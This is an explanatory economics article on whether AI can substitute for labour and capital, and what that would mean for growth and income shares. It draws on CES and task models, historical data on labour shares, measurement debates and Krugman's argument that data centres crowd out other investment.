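# Whether artificial intelligence can replace labour and capital in production, and what that means for growth and income shares

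## How inputs share income, and why substitution decides it

A factor of production is an input that is paid for its contribution to output. Classical economists counted three: labour (people's work), capital (the machines, buildings and other equipment that people have made) and land. In industrial economies, workers have long received roughly 60 to 70 percent of all income, and the rest has gone to the owners of capital, a group that usually includes landowners. Most economists explain this split by saying that production needs both labour and capital. A factory makes nothing without staff, who would make very little without the factory, so neither workers nor owners can take all the income.

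Artificial intelligence (AI) challenges that explanation. It consists of software and the computers that run it, which firms build, buy and own, so it is capital by any ordinary definition. Yet it can do work that until recently only people could do. If capital can do labour's work, production may no longer need both. The effects on economic growth and the division of income would then depend above all on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure with a single number, the elasticity of substitution.

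### What an input earns

A production function is a formula for the quantity of output that given quantities of inputs produce. With two inputs, it is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. Models with only these two inputs count everything productive other than labour as capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel on automation and inequality, uses "capital" in this broad sense, which includes a barber's chair and scissors as well as factory equipment.

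The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay fixed. It normally falls as the input becomes more plentiful. For example, a carpenter who already has a hammer gains little from a second one. An input's marginal product also normally rises when there is more of the other input, so the second hammer becomes more useful when another carpenter arrives.

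Competition pushes the pay of each input towards its marginal product, the amount that one more unit of it adds to output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the models in this field, give the standard reason: a rival firm will bid for any input that earns less than it adds, and no firm will keep one that costs more than it adds. Suppose that ten barbers in a town take in $1,000 an hour between them, and that takings would drop by $60 if one went home. A shop that paid $50 would lose its barber to a shop offering $55, and no shop would pay $70, so the wage settles at $60. The ten barbers earn $600, so the labour share, the fraction of income that workers receive, is 60 percent. The other 40 percent, the capital share, goes to whoever owns the chairs and the premises. If there are constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs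 doubles output, Euler's theorem guarantees that paying each input its marginal product uses up the takings exactly.

In real markets, firms with some power over their prices keep a profit on top of what they pay for inputs. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, assumes that firms charge about 11 percent above cost, which leaves a tenth of output as profit. Profit goes to owners, so it counts as capital income when income is split only between labour and capital. Market power, as well as machines, can therefore raise the capital share.

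### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 percent. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 2 percent more machines per worker, σ is 2.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, also determines how much relative prices change when quantities change, and therefore how inputs share income. If machines per worker increase by 1 percent, firms will use the extra machines only if the price of machines relative to wages falls by 1/σ percent. At σ = 2 the price falls by half a percent, less than the gain in quantity, so the owners of machines earn more relative to workers. At σ = 0.5 it falls by 2 percent and they earn less. Inputs with σ below 1 are called gross complements, and the one that grows more plentiful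 earns a smaller share of income. Inputs with σ above 1 are called gross substitutes, and the one that grows more plentiful earns a larger share.

Substitution affects spending on consumer goods in the same way. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which has few substitutes. When food was scarce, its price was so high that it took a larger share of people's spending than it does now. Factory goods were easy to substitute for handmade ones, so people spent a larger share of their budgets on them as factories multiplied. Left and right shoes are the extreme case, with σ equal to zero, because people buy them in pairs whatever each costs.

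To put numbers on this, economists mostly use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how heavily capital counts. The parameter ρ (rho) is another way of expressing σ. It is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit is the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), which is standard in introductory courses.

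The shares follow in two steps. Differentiating the function gives a marginal product of aK^(ρ − 1) × Y^(1 − ρ) for capital and (1 − a)L^(ρ − 1) × Y^(1 − ρ) for labour. Multiplying each by the quantity of its input gives the two incomes, and when one is divided by the other the output terms cancel:

capital share / labour share = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^ρ

If capital grows faster than labour, K/L rises. The ratio of capital income to labour income then falls if ρ is negative and rises if ρ is positive. If ρ = 0, the ratio stays at a/(1 − a) however much capital accumulates.

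A hypothetical economy has an output of 100, of which capital earns 40. K and L are measured in units that make both start at 1, so a equals 0.4. Capital then grows tenfold while the workforce stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output | Capital share | Income of capital | Income of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| σ = 0.5 | 156 | 6% | 10 | 146 |
| σ = 1 | 251 | 40% | 100 | 151 |
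| σ = 2 | 348 | 68% | 236 | 112 |
| Perfect substitutes | 460 | 87% | 400 | 60 |

At σ = 0.5, the owners have ten times as many machines but earn a quarter of what they earned before, because the return on each machine has dropped by about 98 percent. Further saving would not restore their income, since output can never exceed 167 while the workforce is fixed. At σ = 2, output has no ceiling, and a second tenfold increase in machines would take it above 2,100. Trammell and Korinek state the underlying difference, which is that production requires some of each input when σ is 1 or below, whereas either input can produce something alone when σ is above 1.

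The last column shows that labour's income rises in every case except perfect substitution, where it stays the same. At σ = 2, workers earn nearly twice as much as before even though their share falls from 60 percent to 32, because total income rises by a larger factor than their share falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) proves a related result for competitive economies with constant returns. For any given amount of capital per worker, some labour share yields the highest wage, and if the actual share is above that level, more automation raises wages while lowering the share. A falling labour share is therefore not by itself evidence that workers are getting poorer, though it does mean that their income is falling relative to the owners'.

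Trammell and Patel illustrate the two sides of σ = 1 with a desert in which a few people own all the wells. If one owner digs another well, the price of water falls slightly and that owner earns more. If all of them dig until the desert becomes a swamp, the price falls by more than the quantity grows, so together they earn less than before, and the people who use water get the gain. The same would happen with AI if something that only labour can supply stayed essential. The price of AI would fall faster than its quantity grew, and labour's share of income might even rise. This is the Baumol regime, named after William Baumol, who explained why services such as live music take a growing part of spending. If robots and computers can do everything that matters, they stay useful as they multiply, spending on them keeps rising, and their owners' share of income climbs towards 100 percent. This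 is the Jevons regime, named after Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

These formulas treat better machines as more machines. If each computer does twice the work, effective K doubles, so cheap and improving AI has the same consequences as adding machines. The relation can also be written in terms of prices. If the rental price of AI halves relative to the wage, the ratio of AI's income to labour's doubles at σ = 2 and falls by about 30 percent at σ = 0.5. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Is Software Eating the World?* to look for AI's effects in official statistics. They caution that σ governs how firms change their mix of inputs, but the gain in output also depends on whether AI helps with the tasks that are limiting production and whether firms have reorganised to use it.

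σ is also assumed to be constant, which keeps the algebra short. Trammell and Korinek concede that the true value may depend on how scarce each input is and may change over time. In one model they review, by William Nordhaus, AI raises σ from below 1 to above it, which moves the economy from the first row of results in the table to the third. If that happens, even a good estimate of σ from past data could mislead about the future.

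### Where intelligence enters

The function above has terms for capital (K) and labour (L) but none for intelligence, because until now intelligence has come bundled with human labour. A firm that hires a bricklayer gets both physical work and the judgement about where to lay the next brick. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper on growth and catastrophic risk, divides production into "hardware", which is all physical action, and "software", which is the information that starts and guides it. People and machines are substitutes in supplying hardware, but hardware and software are complements. For example, an excavator can replace the physical work of fifty labourers but still needs a driver.

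This gives one plausible reason why capital and labour have needed each other. For two centuries machines took over physical action, and each new machine increased the demand for people to direct it. Digital software has taken over part of the directing. As long as software cannot do all of it, the paper treats human thought as a gross complement to computers and a limit on output. If AI could do all of it, capital would supply both the physical action and the direction. Korinek, in slides on the Bank of England's website, compares this change with earlier ones. In the Malthusian age, land was the bottleneck and labour was the reproducible input, because populations grew to match the food supply. In the industrial age, labour became the bottleneck and capital the reproducible input. In an age of AI, both labour and capital would be reproducible.

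Economists have written this into production functions in three main ways, and the choice does a good deal to settle the answer in advance.

**AI added to labour.** The simplest model treats machines as extra workers. Trammell and Korinek present a version, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, in which owners can use capital either as ordinary equipment or as robots. Total labour is then H + SAK, where H is the human workforce, S is the fraction of capital that owners use as robots, and A is the productivity of capital. The model adds robots to people because it treats them as perfect substitutes, so σ between them is infinite. While a robot costs more than the worker it would replace, nobody rents one, and all capital goes into equipment, which raises wages. Once the robot's price falls below the wage, owners start to build robots, and from then on the cost of a robot caps what a worker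 can earn. In this model, robots can be perfect substitutes for workers even while they are too expensive to use, and statistics from that period would not show it.

**AI as a separate input in a nested function.** Here the modeller combines AI and labour in an inner CES function and then combines the result with ordinary capital. In the notation of Yango:

y = k^α × (h^ρ + (φa)^ρ)^((1 − α)/ρ)

where k is physical capital, h is hours of work, a is now the stock of AI capital and φ its productivity. The outer layer is Cobb–Douglas, so physical capital always earns the same fraction α of what firms pay for inputs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of developing countries, adopts the same outer layer because the long-run share of capital has been stable in most economies. That leaves labour and AI to divide the remainder, and σ in the inner layer decides the division.

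The nested form separates two thresholds that a function with only two inputs does not distinguish. More AI lowers the labour share when σ is above 1, but it lowers the wage only when σ is above 1/α, which is about 3 if physical capital earns a third of income. Between these thresholds, AI takes over work that people did but makes the whole economy productive enough to raise their pay. Suppose that physical capital earns 33 percent of income, labour 60 and AI 7, and that AI grows tenfold while the other two inputs stay fixed. At σ = 2, the labour share falls to 49 percent and the wage rises by about 7 percent. At σ = 5, the share falls to 39 percent and the wage drops by about 7 percent. Yango describes everything below the upper threshold as "complementarity", which fits the effect on wages. In the vocabulary of income shares, however, σ = 2 makes AI and labour gross substitutes, so readers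 have to check which sense an author intends.

Nesting also means there is more than one σ. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) combine AI with a bundle of college-educated labour and equipment and leave less educated workers outside it. They estimate an elasticity a little below 1 between AI and that bundle. A modeller who grouped the inputs differently would be estimating a different elasticity.

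**AI as capital that takes over tasks.** A task model assumes that output needs many tasks and that each one is done by labour or by capital. In the version that Trammell and Korinek set out, which goes back to Joseph Zeira, capital can do a fraction β of the tasks and people must do the rest. Within an automatable task a machine replaces a person completely. Between tasks σ applies as before, since a shortage of one is only partly made good by plenty of another. If capital is abundant enough to take every task it can do, the many tasks collapse into a CES function of total capital and total labour, and the ratio of shares becomes

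capital share / labour share = (β/(1 − β))^(1 − ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

Here, progress in AI means a higher β, which can raise the capital share even when σ is well below 1. If σ is 0.5 and there are four units of capital per unit of labour, capital earns 20 percent of income when half the tasks are automated. If machines become able to do two thirds of the tasks, capital's share rises to 50 percent, output rises by about 40 percent, and the wage falls by about 12 percent. If capital then grows tenfold, its share falls to 9 percent and the wage more than triples. With σ below 1, automation raises capital's share while accumulation lowers it, so people who expect machines to do far more can still disagree about how income will be divided.

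Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* applies the task approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every kind of economically valuable work. The amount done of each kind of work is X = L + Q/α, where L is human work, Q is the computing power (compute) that runs the AI, and α (a different quantity from Yango's) is the compute the AI needs to match one unit of human work. The plus sign means that people and computers are perfect substitutes in every kind of work, but α differs between kinds, so people could remain much cheaper than AI at some of them.

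### Whether AI is a new factor

In *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025) propose counting "digital labor" as a factor of production beside capital and human labour. They define it as the ability of AI systems to do cognitive work on their own, and they give several reasons for putting it in a separate category. Many users can share one trained model at once, at almost no extra cost per copy. The model can improve with use, whereas a machine wears out, but it can also become worthless within months when a better one appears. It replaces people at some tasks and helps them at others. They cite human capital as a precedent. Economists at first resisted treating education as a kind of capital, then accepted it, and in 1992 a growth model that included it explained the differences between countries much better.

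Their strongest argument concerns measurement. When AI raises output without any visible change in hours or equipment, statisticians record the gain as total factor productivity, the residual that measured inputs do not explain, and nobody can tell where it came from. Bontadini and colleagues also note that national accounts have no separate line for AI and spread it over software, computing equipment and data. But they respond by measuring AI more carefully as capital, which suggests that better statistics do not require a third factor. Farach and colleagues anticipate the objection that AI is one more technology investment, and answer that a separate category makes its contribution visible and easier to manage. That is a reason to give AI a separate line in the accounts, but it does not explain how AI affects wages.

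*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) instead classes AGI as capital, because firms own it, it depreciates, it needs upkeep and it draws no wage. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, use an intermediate category, "artificial labour", which behaves like labour in production but is accumulated and owned like capital. In all three papers, the income goes to the owner, which is what matters for factor shares. Farach and colleagues themselves say that the pay of digital labour is the return to its owner.

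In the model with robots as extra workers, Trammell and Korinek show that the combined share of income going to people and robots stays constant because the production function is Cobb–Douglas. The human part of that share falls to zero. If statistics counted robots' earnings as labour income, they would show a stable labour share despite this fall.

The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, rather than on the symbol used for artificial labour. Edhan and Hellman give artificial labour its own symbol and its own stock, and still find that its growth raises or lowers the income of human workers depending on how readily it replaces them.

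## How stable the labour and capital shares have been

Capital per worker in rich countries has grown many times over since the nineteenth century. That growth should have raised capital's share of income if capital and labour were gross substitutes, and lowered it if they were gross complements, unless something else offset the effect. Economists have therefore studied past income shares for evidence on whether machines replace workers or complement them.

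### The constancy that Keynes and Kaldor found

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1939 that the stability of labour's share was "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics. In 1957 another Cambridge economist, Nicholas Kaldor, made it one of his stylised facts, rough regularities that any theory of growth ought to explain. Kaldor also held that output per worker and capital per worker keep growing, that growth rates differ between countries, and that neither the return on capital nor the ratio of capital to output has a trend. Simple arithmetic ties these last two to the capital share:

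capital share = rate of return on capital × (capital / output)

If capital is worth three years of output and earns 10 percent a year, its share is 30 percent, and the share stays there as long as neither number changes.

Robert Solow doubted in 1958 that labour's share was "one of the great constants of nature", and "stable" has always been a loose description. Trammell and Patel put the capital share in the developed world at between 20 and 40 percent over its history, which implies a labour share of between 60 and 80 percent. That range is still narrow compared with the growth in capital. In the hypothetical economy of the previous section, a tenfold rise in capital with σ at 0.5 cut the capital share from 40 percent to 6 percent.

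A steady share does not prove that σ equals 1. Better technology can raise what each hour of work produces, which has the same effect as adding workers. If this effective labour grows as fast as capital, the shares stay constant at any σ. Steady shares could also result from two offsetting forces, with automation raising capital's share while capital accumulation lowers it.

### Piketty's inference

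In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, by contrast, the French economist Thomas Piketty used a longer record to argue that capital has been a gross substitute for labour for centuries, so capital's share of income rises when the rich accumulate more of it.

The argument rests on the ratio of a country's wealth to its annual income, and on the capital share in Britain and France. *Capital is Back* (Piketty and Zucman, 2013) puts the wealth-income ratio at 600 to 700 percent in Europe in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In the eight largest developed economies, the ratio was only 200 to 300 percent in 1970 but had recovered to between 400 and 600 percent by 2010. Zucman's lecture slides, *Econ 133*, chart the capital share in Britain and France from 1820 to 2010. The share was higher in the nineteenth century than it is today, and it dipped in the middle of the twentieth.

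The ratio of capital to income and capital's share of income fell and rose together. If capital and labour were gross complements, the two would have moved in opposite directions, because capital that became scarce after the wars would have earned a larger share. A 1 percent rise in the ratio changes the capital share by (1 − 1/σ) percent, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. At σ = 1.5 the share rises by a third of a percent, and at σ = 0.5 it falls by 1 percent. Piketty estimated from the historical data that σ lies between 1.3 and 1.6, in a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*.

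Trammell and Patel object that this would make the rough constancy of the capital share a coincidence. They also point out that if labour had not been a bottleneck, capital could have sustained growth by producing more capital, and each improvement in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate. But the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, whereas they would have concentrated on saving capital if labour had not been a bottleneck. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, for example, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers.

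Trammell and Patel offer other explanations for the dip in the mid-twentieth century. Britain and France regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, which may have held down its income. Consumers may have shifted their spending towards goods that need less capital. It is also possible that σ is high only over a limited range, because an economy short of machines can easily absorb one doubling of its capital but would struggle to absorb another.

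### Rognlie's reply

Matthew Rognlie, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the most detailed answer to Piketty. In *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* (2014), he made three points, about depreciation, the prices of capital goods, and housing.

Depreciation is the value that capital loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Gross income includes the money needed to replace this loss, and net income leaves it out. Piketty used net income, and Rognlie agrees with that choice because an owner who collects $1 in rent while the building loses $0.40 in value is only $0.60 better off. But economists nearly always estimate σ for gross output, and the net figure is always lower. Suppose capital earns 10 percent a year gross and loses 5 percent to depreciation. If accumulation lowers the gross return by a tenth, to 9 percent, the net return falls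 by a fifth, from 5 percent to 4. Using realistic numbers for the United States, Rognlie calculated that the net σ is about two thirds of the gross one, so Piketty's argument requires a gross σ of nearly 2.3 to reach a net σ of 1.5. Of the 31 published estimates Rognlie tallied, 30 were below 2.

Piketty and Zucman's ratios also use the market value of capital, whereas the formula for σ refers to its quantity. If a growing population bids up the rent on a fixed amount of land, the price of the land rises too. The land's value and income then increase together although its quantity hasn't changed, so their joint movement is not evidence about σ. Between 1970 and 2010, national wealth in the eight countries rose by an average of 2.2 years of income, but only by about a third of a year without the gains from rising asset prices.

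Housing accounts for much of the remaining rise in the capital share. Over the same four decades, housing's contribution to the net capital share rose by 3.4 percentage points on average, while that of all other capital fell by 1.9 points. Housing also doesn't support a high σ for the economy as a whole, because that would require people to switch readily to other goods when rents rise. They have instead spent a growing part of their budgets on housing.

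*Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) extended the comparison back to 1948 for the G7, seven large advanced economies. The table gives net capital income as a percentage of private-sector income for three of them.

| Country | Housing, 1950s | Housing, 1970s | Housing, 2000s | Other capital, 1950s | Other capital, 1970s | Other capital, 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
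| United States | 5.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 22.0 | 18.6 | 19.4 |
| France | 3.6 | 5.9 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 17.9 | 18.0 |
| United Kingdom | 1.2 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 27.2 | 18.3 | 23.4 |

In all three countries, non-housing capital earned a smaller share of income in the 2000s than in the 1950s. Rognlie attributes most of the growth in housing's share to more expensive construction and scarcer land. On this account, capital's share rose because one kind of capital became scarce, as expected with gross complements.

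Much of this housing income is rent that statisticians impute to homeowners as if they paid it to themselves, so it has little to do with machines and workers. Within companies, which use both, the change in net shares between 1948 and 2010 altered pay growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year. Kaldor's description fits that period well as a whole but misses large swings within it. From 1975 to 1988, for example, the rise in the corporate capital share reduced pay growth by more than half a percentage point a year.

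Rognlie's evidence undermines Piketty's estimate of σ but doesn't settle the whole historical question. Trammell and Patel credit Rognlie with showing that capital and its share moved in opposite directions in Britain and France during the twentieth century. Rognlie's 2014 note has a narrower finding, that non-housing capital has risen slightly relative to income since 1970 while its share has fallen slightly, on average across eight countries. Neither data set covers the drop from nineteenth-century levels. Rognlie adds that most wealth in the distant past was farmland, so that period offers little guidance on what happens when people accumulate equipment.

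### The fall in the US labour share

The labour share in the United States stopped being stable in about 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official series, defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, including benefits. For decades it moved between about 62 and 65 percent, according to Platypus Economics' *No, the K-Shaped Economy Isn't Over*. In 2000 it was about 64 percent in the nonfarm business sector. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.7 percent, the lowest level since the series began in 1947, according to the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The previous low was 52.8 percent, one quarter earlier (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

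The labour share falls whenever the value of an hour's output grows faster than an hour's pay. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4 percent, while hourly pay rose by only 0.7 percent after consumer price inflation. This happened while unemployment was low, which is unusual. In most business cycles before 2000, low unemployment strengthened workers' bargaining power and raised their share, according to econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*. The labour share rose briefly during the pandemic, when employers were short of staff, but Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports that labour's position has worsened markedly since then.

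Other series also show a fall, but at different levels. The *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised by Slashdot, divided employees' pay by gross domestic income, the total income earned in the country. Autor and Kausik report labour's share of gross domestic product. The economist Joel Prakken's *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) adjusts the business-sector share for taxes.

| Measure | Earlier level | Later level |
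|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation in nonfarm business output (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | about 64% in 2000 | 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Private nonfarm business share with production taxes removed (Haver Analytics) | 69% in 2000 | 61% in 2022 |
| Employees' pay in gross domestic income (*Wall Street Journal*) | 58% in 1980 | 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Labour's share of gross domestic product (Autor and Kausik) | 67.8% in 1987 | 58.4% in 2019 |

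The differences come from who counts as a worker and what counts as income. The BLS adds an estimate for the labour income of the self-employed, which measures based on employees' pay leave out. Gross domestic income also covers activities that the nonfarm business sector excludes, such as government and owner-occupied housing. Statisticians value government output at cost, so labour receives all of the income from it except an allowance for depreciation. Labour receives almost none of the income from owner-occupied housing. The labour share is also higher when depreciation is subtracted from income. Depreciation was about 16 percent of US output in 2013, and at that rate a labour share of 51.4 percent of gross income is 61 percent of net income. Levels from different series are therefore not comparable, and a fall in the labour share can only be measured within one series.

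### Disputes about measurement

Some economists argue that much of the decline comes from how statisticians keep the accounts. The most radical version of this argument concerns intellectual property products, which are software, research and development, and artistic works. Until 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, treated software that a business bought or wrote as a running cost, like electricity. It then reclassified software as investment, followed by research and artistic works in 2013, and revised earlier years to match.

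Suppose a company pays its programmers $1 million to write software for its own use. Under the old rule, their wages counted as a cost of producing whatever the company sold. Under the new rule, the software counts as an extra $1 million of output, and statisticians assign all of that extra income to capital. Labour's share is therefore lower, even though the programmers earn the same.

Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2016), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, reversed these changes and recalculated the US labour share since 1947. The share declines for decades under the current rules but has no trend under the old ones. In their figures for private industry, the reclassification lowered employees' share of value added in 1947 only slightly, from 51.5 to 51.1 percent. By 2016 firms were spending so much on software and research that it lowered the share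 from 52.2 to 49.8 percent.

Koh and colleagues do not want to return to the old rules. They argue that giving capital all the income from these investments is an arbitrary and extreme assumption, and they find that milder assumptions also remove the trend. However, nobody observes how the income is divided, and a company that owns valuable software does collect a return on it. Their result shows that the decline is closely connected with the growth of software and research, but not whether that growth is an effect of accounting or a real shift of income to the owners of such assets. The same rule applies when a company develops AI software for itself, so a boom in such spending would lower the measured labour share even before the software replaced any workers.

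A second dispute is over whether to measure the shares in gross or net income. Bridgman (2017), in *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?*, subtracted depreciation and production taxes from US income, arguing that neither makes the owners of capital richer. The gross labour share was then at its lowest on record, but the net share was within its historical range, and other high-income countries showed the same contrast. The two measures differ because software and computers wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings, so a growing part of gross capital income goes on replacing them. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who documented a worldwide fall in the labour share, replied that the gross and net shares have mostly moved together. Rognlie observes that their data start in 1975, after much of the gap had opened.

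Tariffs have made production taxes matter again in the 2020s. Customs duties are part of the value of business output, but neither workers nor owners receive them. The BLS leaves them in the total, so higher tariffs lower labour's share without raising capital's. Prakken took them out and found that the labour share did not fall between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. The adjusted share still fell by 8 points between 2000 and 2022, so tariffs can explain only the latest part of the decline.

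Self-employment has made the labour share hard to measure for much longer. A shopkeeper's income is partly a wage and partly a return on the shop, and no record separates the two. Workers' measured share in the United States rose sharply in the first half of the twentieth century, largely because people left farms and small businesses for paid jobs. The BLS assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin showed that this assumption probably exaggerates the recent decline in the labour share. Equitable Growth's *Labor's share lost?* reports that they still found a decline after correcting for it.

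Gilbert Cette, Lorraine Koehl and Thomas Philippon combined this correction with two others in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling*. They accounted for income from residential property and examined how the choice of first and last years affects the result. Labour's share in many countries was near its post-war peak in the mid-1970s, so a series that starts then will almost certainly show a decline. With all three corrections, they found no general decline across advanced economies. The exception was the United States after 2000, which they called a puzzle.

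Conversable Economist's *Digging into Capital and Labor Income Shares* (2015) reports uncorrected OECD figures in which labour's share fell in 26 of 30 developed economies between 1990 and 2009, and the median dropped from 66.1 to 61.7 percent. But Autor and Kausik found that the labour share rose slightly on average in eleven other industrial countries from 1995 to 2021. A worldwide decline is therefore doubtful. A US decline since 2000 is much better established, though its size depends on how one treats software and depreciation.

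### Rival causes

Economists have proposed several explanations for the US decline, and they have different implications for AI.

Karabarbounis and Neiman argue that falling prices for investment goods, especially computers, led firms to use more capital in place of labour. This lowers labour's share only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1. In that case, spending on equipment should have grown, and so should the value of equipment relative to income. Rognlie found no such increase in the value of equipment.

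**Market power.** Higher markups over cost would raise profits and therefore capital's share. Rognlie split the net capital share of US companies into returns on equipment, buildings and land, plus a remainder for such markups. The remainder accounted for most of the share's rises and falls. Germán Gutiérrez and Philippon argue that competition has weakened in the United States relative to Europe, which would also explain why the two differ. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, corporate profits rose from 7 percent of gross domestic income in 1980 to 11.7 percent in 2025, which is consistent with growing market power. But Rognlie's remainder is weak evidence of market power, because it also includes returns on capital that statisticians don't count, such as brands or unrecorded databases.

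**Globalisation.** Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin emphasise offshoring. If a company moves its assembly lines abroad and keeps its most automated plants at home, labour's share of domestic income falls even though no machine has replaced a worker.

In a task model, automating more tasks raises capital's share even when σ is below 1. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo are the best-known advocates of automation as an explanation for the fall in labour's share. It fits manufacturing, where income has shifted heavily from labour to capital, but manufacturing is also the sector most exposed to offshoring.

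Autor and Kausik add weaker unions and demographic change to the list. These causes can operate together and all lower the labour share, so a fall in the share is not enough to tell them apart.

Most of the fall in labour's share took place before generative AI existed, which limits what the record low of 2026 can show about AI. If weaker competition or offshoring caused the fall, those forces may still be at work, and the share could have kept falling without AI. If automation caused it, the evidence is about industrial robots and office software, which replaced people at some tasks but not at others. To attribute part of the fall to AI, economists would need to show that it accelerated once firms adopted AI, or that it was larger in the industries that use AI most. Prakken suggests that early forms of "agentic capital" may explain the decline from 2000 to 2022, but the article gives no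 evidence to distinguish this from the other causes.

### Krugman on data centres

AI could also lower the demand for labour without doing anyone's work. Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, made this argument in three newsletter posts in October 2026.

In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), Krugman argues that spending on data centres crowds out other investment. When an economy is near full employment, a surge of borrowing raises interest rates, so other firms postpone building factories or homes. AI companies are less sensitive to interest rates because their chips lose value so quickly that interest is a small part of the cost. Since the start of 2023, US investment in information processing and software has risen as a percentage of output, while all other investment has fallen. Both rose during the technology boom of the 1990s, mainly because foreign investors supplied much of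 the money.

In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), Krugman estimates what this means for jobs. A typical data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of fixed assets, so the same money invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Krugman cites a forecast that the largest AI companies will spend over $10 trillion on data centres through 2032, and concludes that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He expects the weaker demand for labour to hold down wages rather than leave ten million more people unemployed. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he adds that labour's share, which was falling before the AI boom, will fall faster as a result.

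The argument depends on data centres crowding out other investment, not on what AI can do. It would hold even if the data centres produced nothing useful, because workers elsewhere would still have less equipment. A fall in other investment since 2023 is only suggestive evidence of crowding out. If government borrowing or tariffs caused much of that fall and of the rise in interest rates, AI is responsible for less of the damage. A new inflow of foreign money would also weaken the effect, as it did in the 1990s.

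Krugman's conclusion about wages is also stronger than the one about income shares. Less equipment per worker lowers wages at any ordinary value of σ, but its effect on labour's share outside the AI sector depends on σ. If labour and ordinary capital are gross complements, that share would fall as equipment became scarcer, and data-centre income, which goes almost entirely to the centres' owners, would further reduce labour's share of total income. If they are gross substitutes, labour's share outside the AI sector would rise and offset part of the effect of the data centres.

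AI chips lose their value within a few years, so much of what a data centre earns must pay for replacements. The boom would therefore lower labour's share of gross income by more than its share of net income, which is measured after depreciation.

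## What studies find about replacing labour with capital

Economists cannot tell from income shares alone how readily capital replaces labour, because technology was changing while machines accumulated. They have therefore tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, from cases in which wages or equipment prices changed for reasons other than technological change. Most estimates are below 1, which means that capital and labour are gross complements. But almost all of them concern machines that people operate, so they are limited evidence about AI.

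### Why σ is hard to measure

A firm that buys more machines per worker may be responding to higher wages, or it may have found a new technology that it would have adopted at any wage. In 1978 the economists Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that data on output, inputs and pay over time cannot separate the two explanations. An equation for the growth of capital per worker shows the difficulty:

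growth of K/L = σ × growth of w/r + (1 − σ) × growth of A_L/A_K

Here w is the wage, r is the rental price of capital, and A_L and A_K are the productivities of labour and capital. Statisticians can measure K/L and w/r but not A_L/A_K. *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) reports that in US private industry from 1987 to 2021, K/L grew by 1.7 percent a year and w/r by 0.9 percent. These growth rates imply a σ of about 1.9 if technology improved both inputs equally, but they fit a σ of 0.5 just as well if labour's productivity grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's.

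Some researchers estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) by making an assumption about how technology changes, and that assumption largely determines the result. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) cites a study of the United States that assumed technology improved the productivity of capital and labour equally and found a σ of 1. Later studies that dropped this assumption found values from 0.5 to 0.9.

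### Building up from factories

Oberfield and Raval avoid the problem by comparing places instead of years. Wages for similar workers differ across the United States, and these differences last for decades, while a machine costs about the same everywhere. Using a census of more than 180,000 manufacturing plants a year, Oberfield and Raval compare how plants in the same industry but different places divide their spending between capital and labour.

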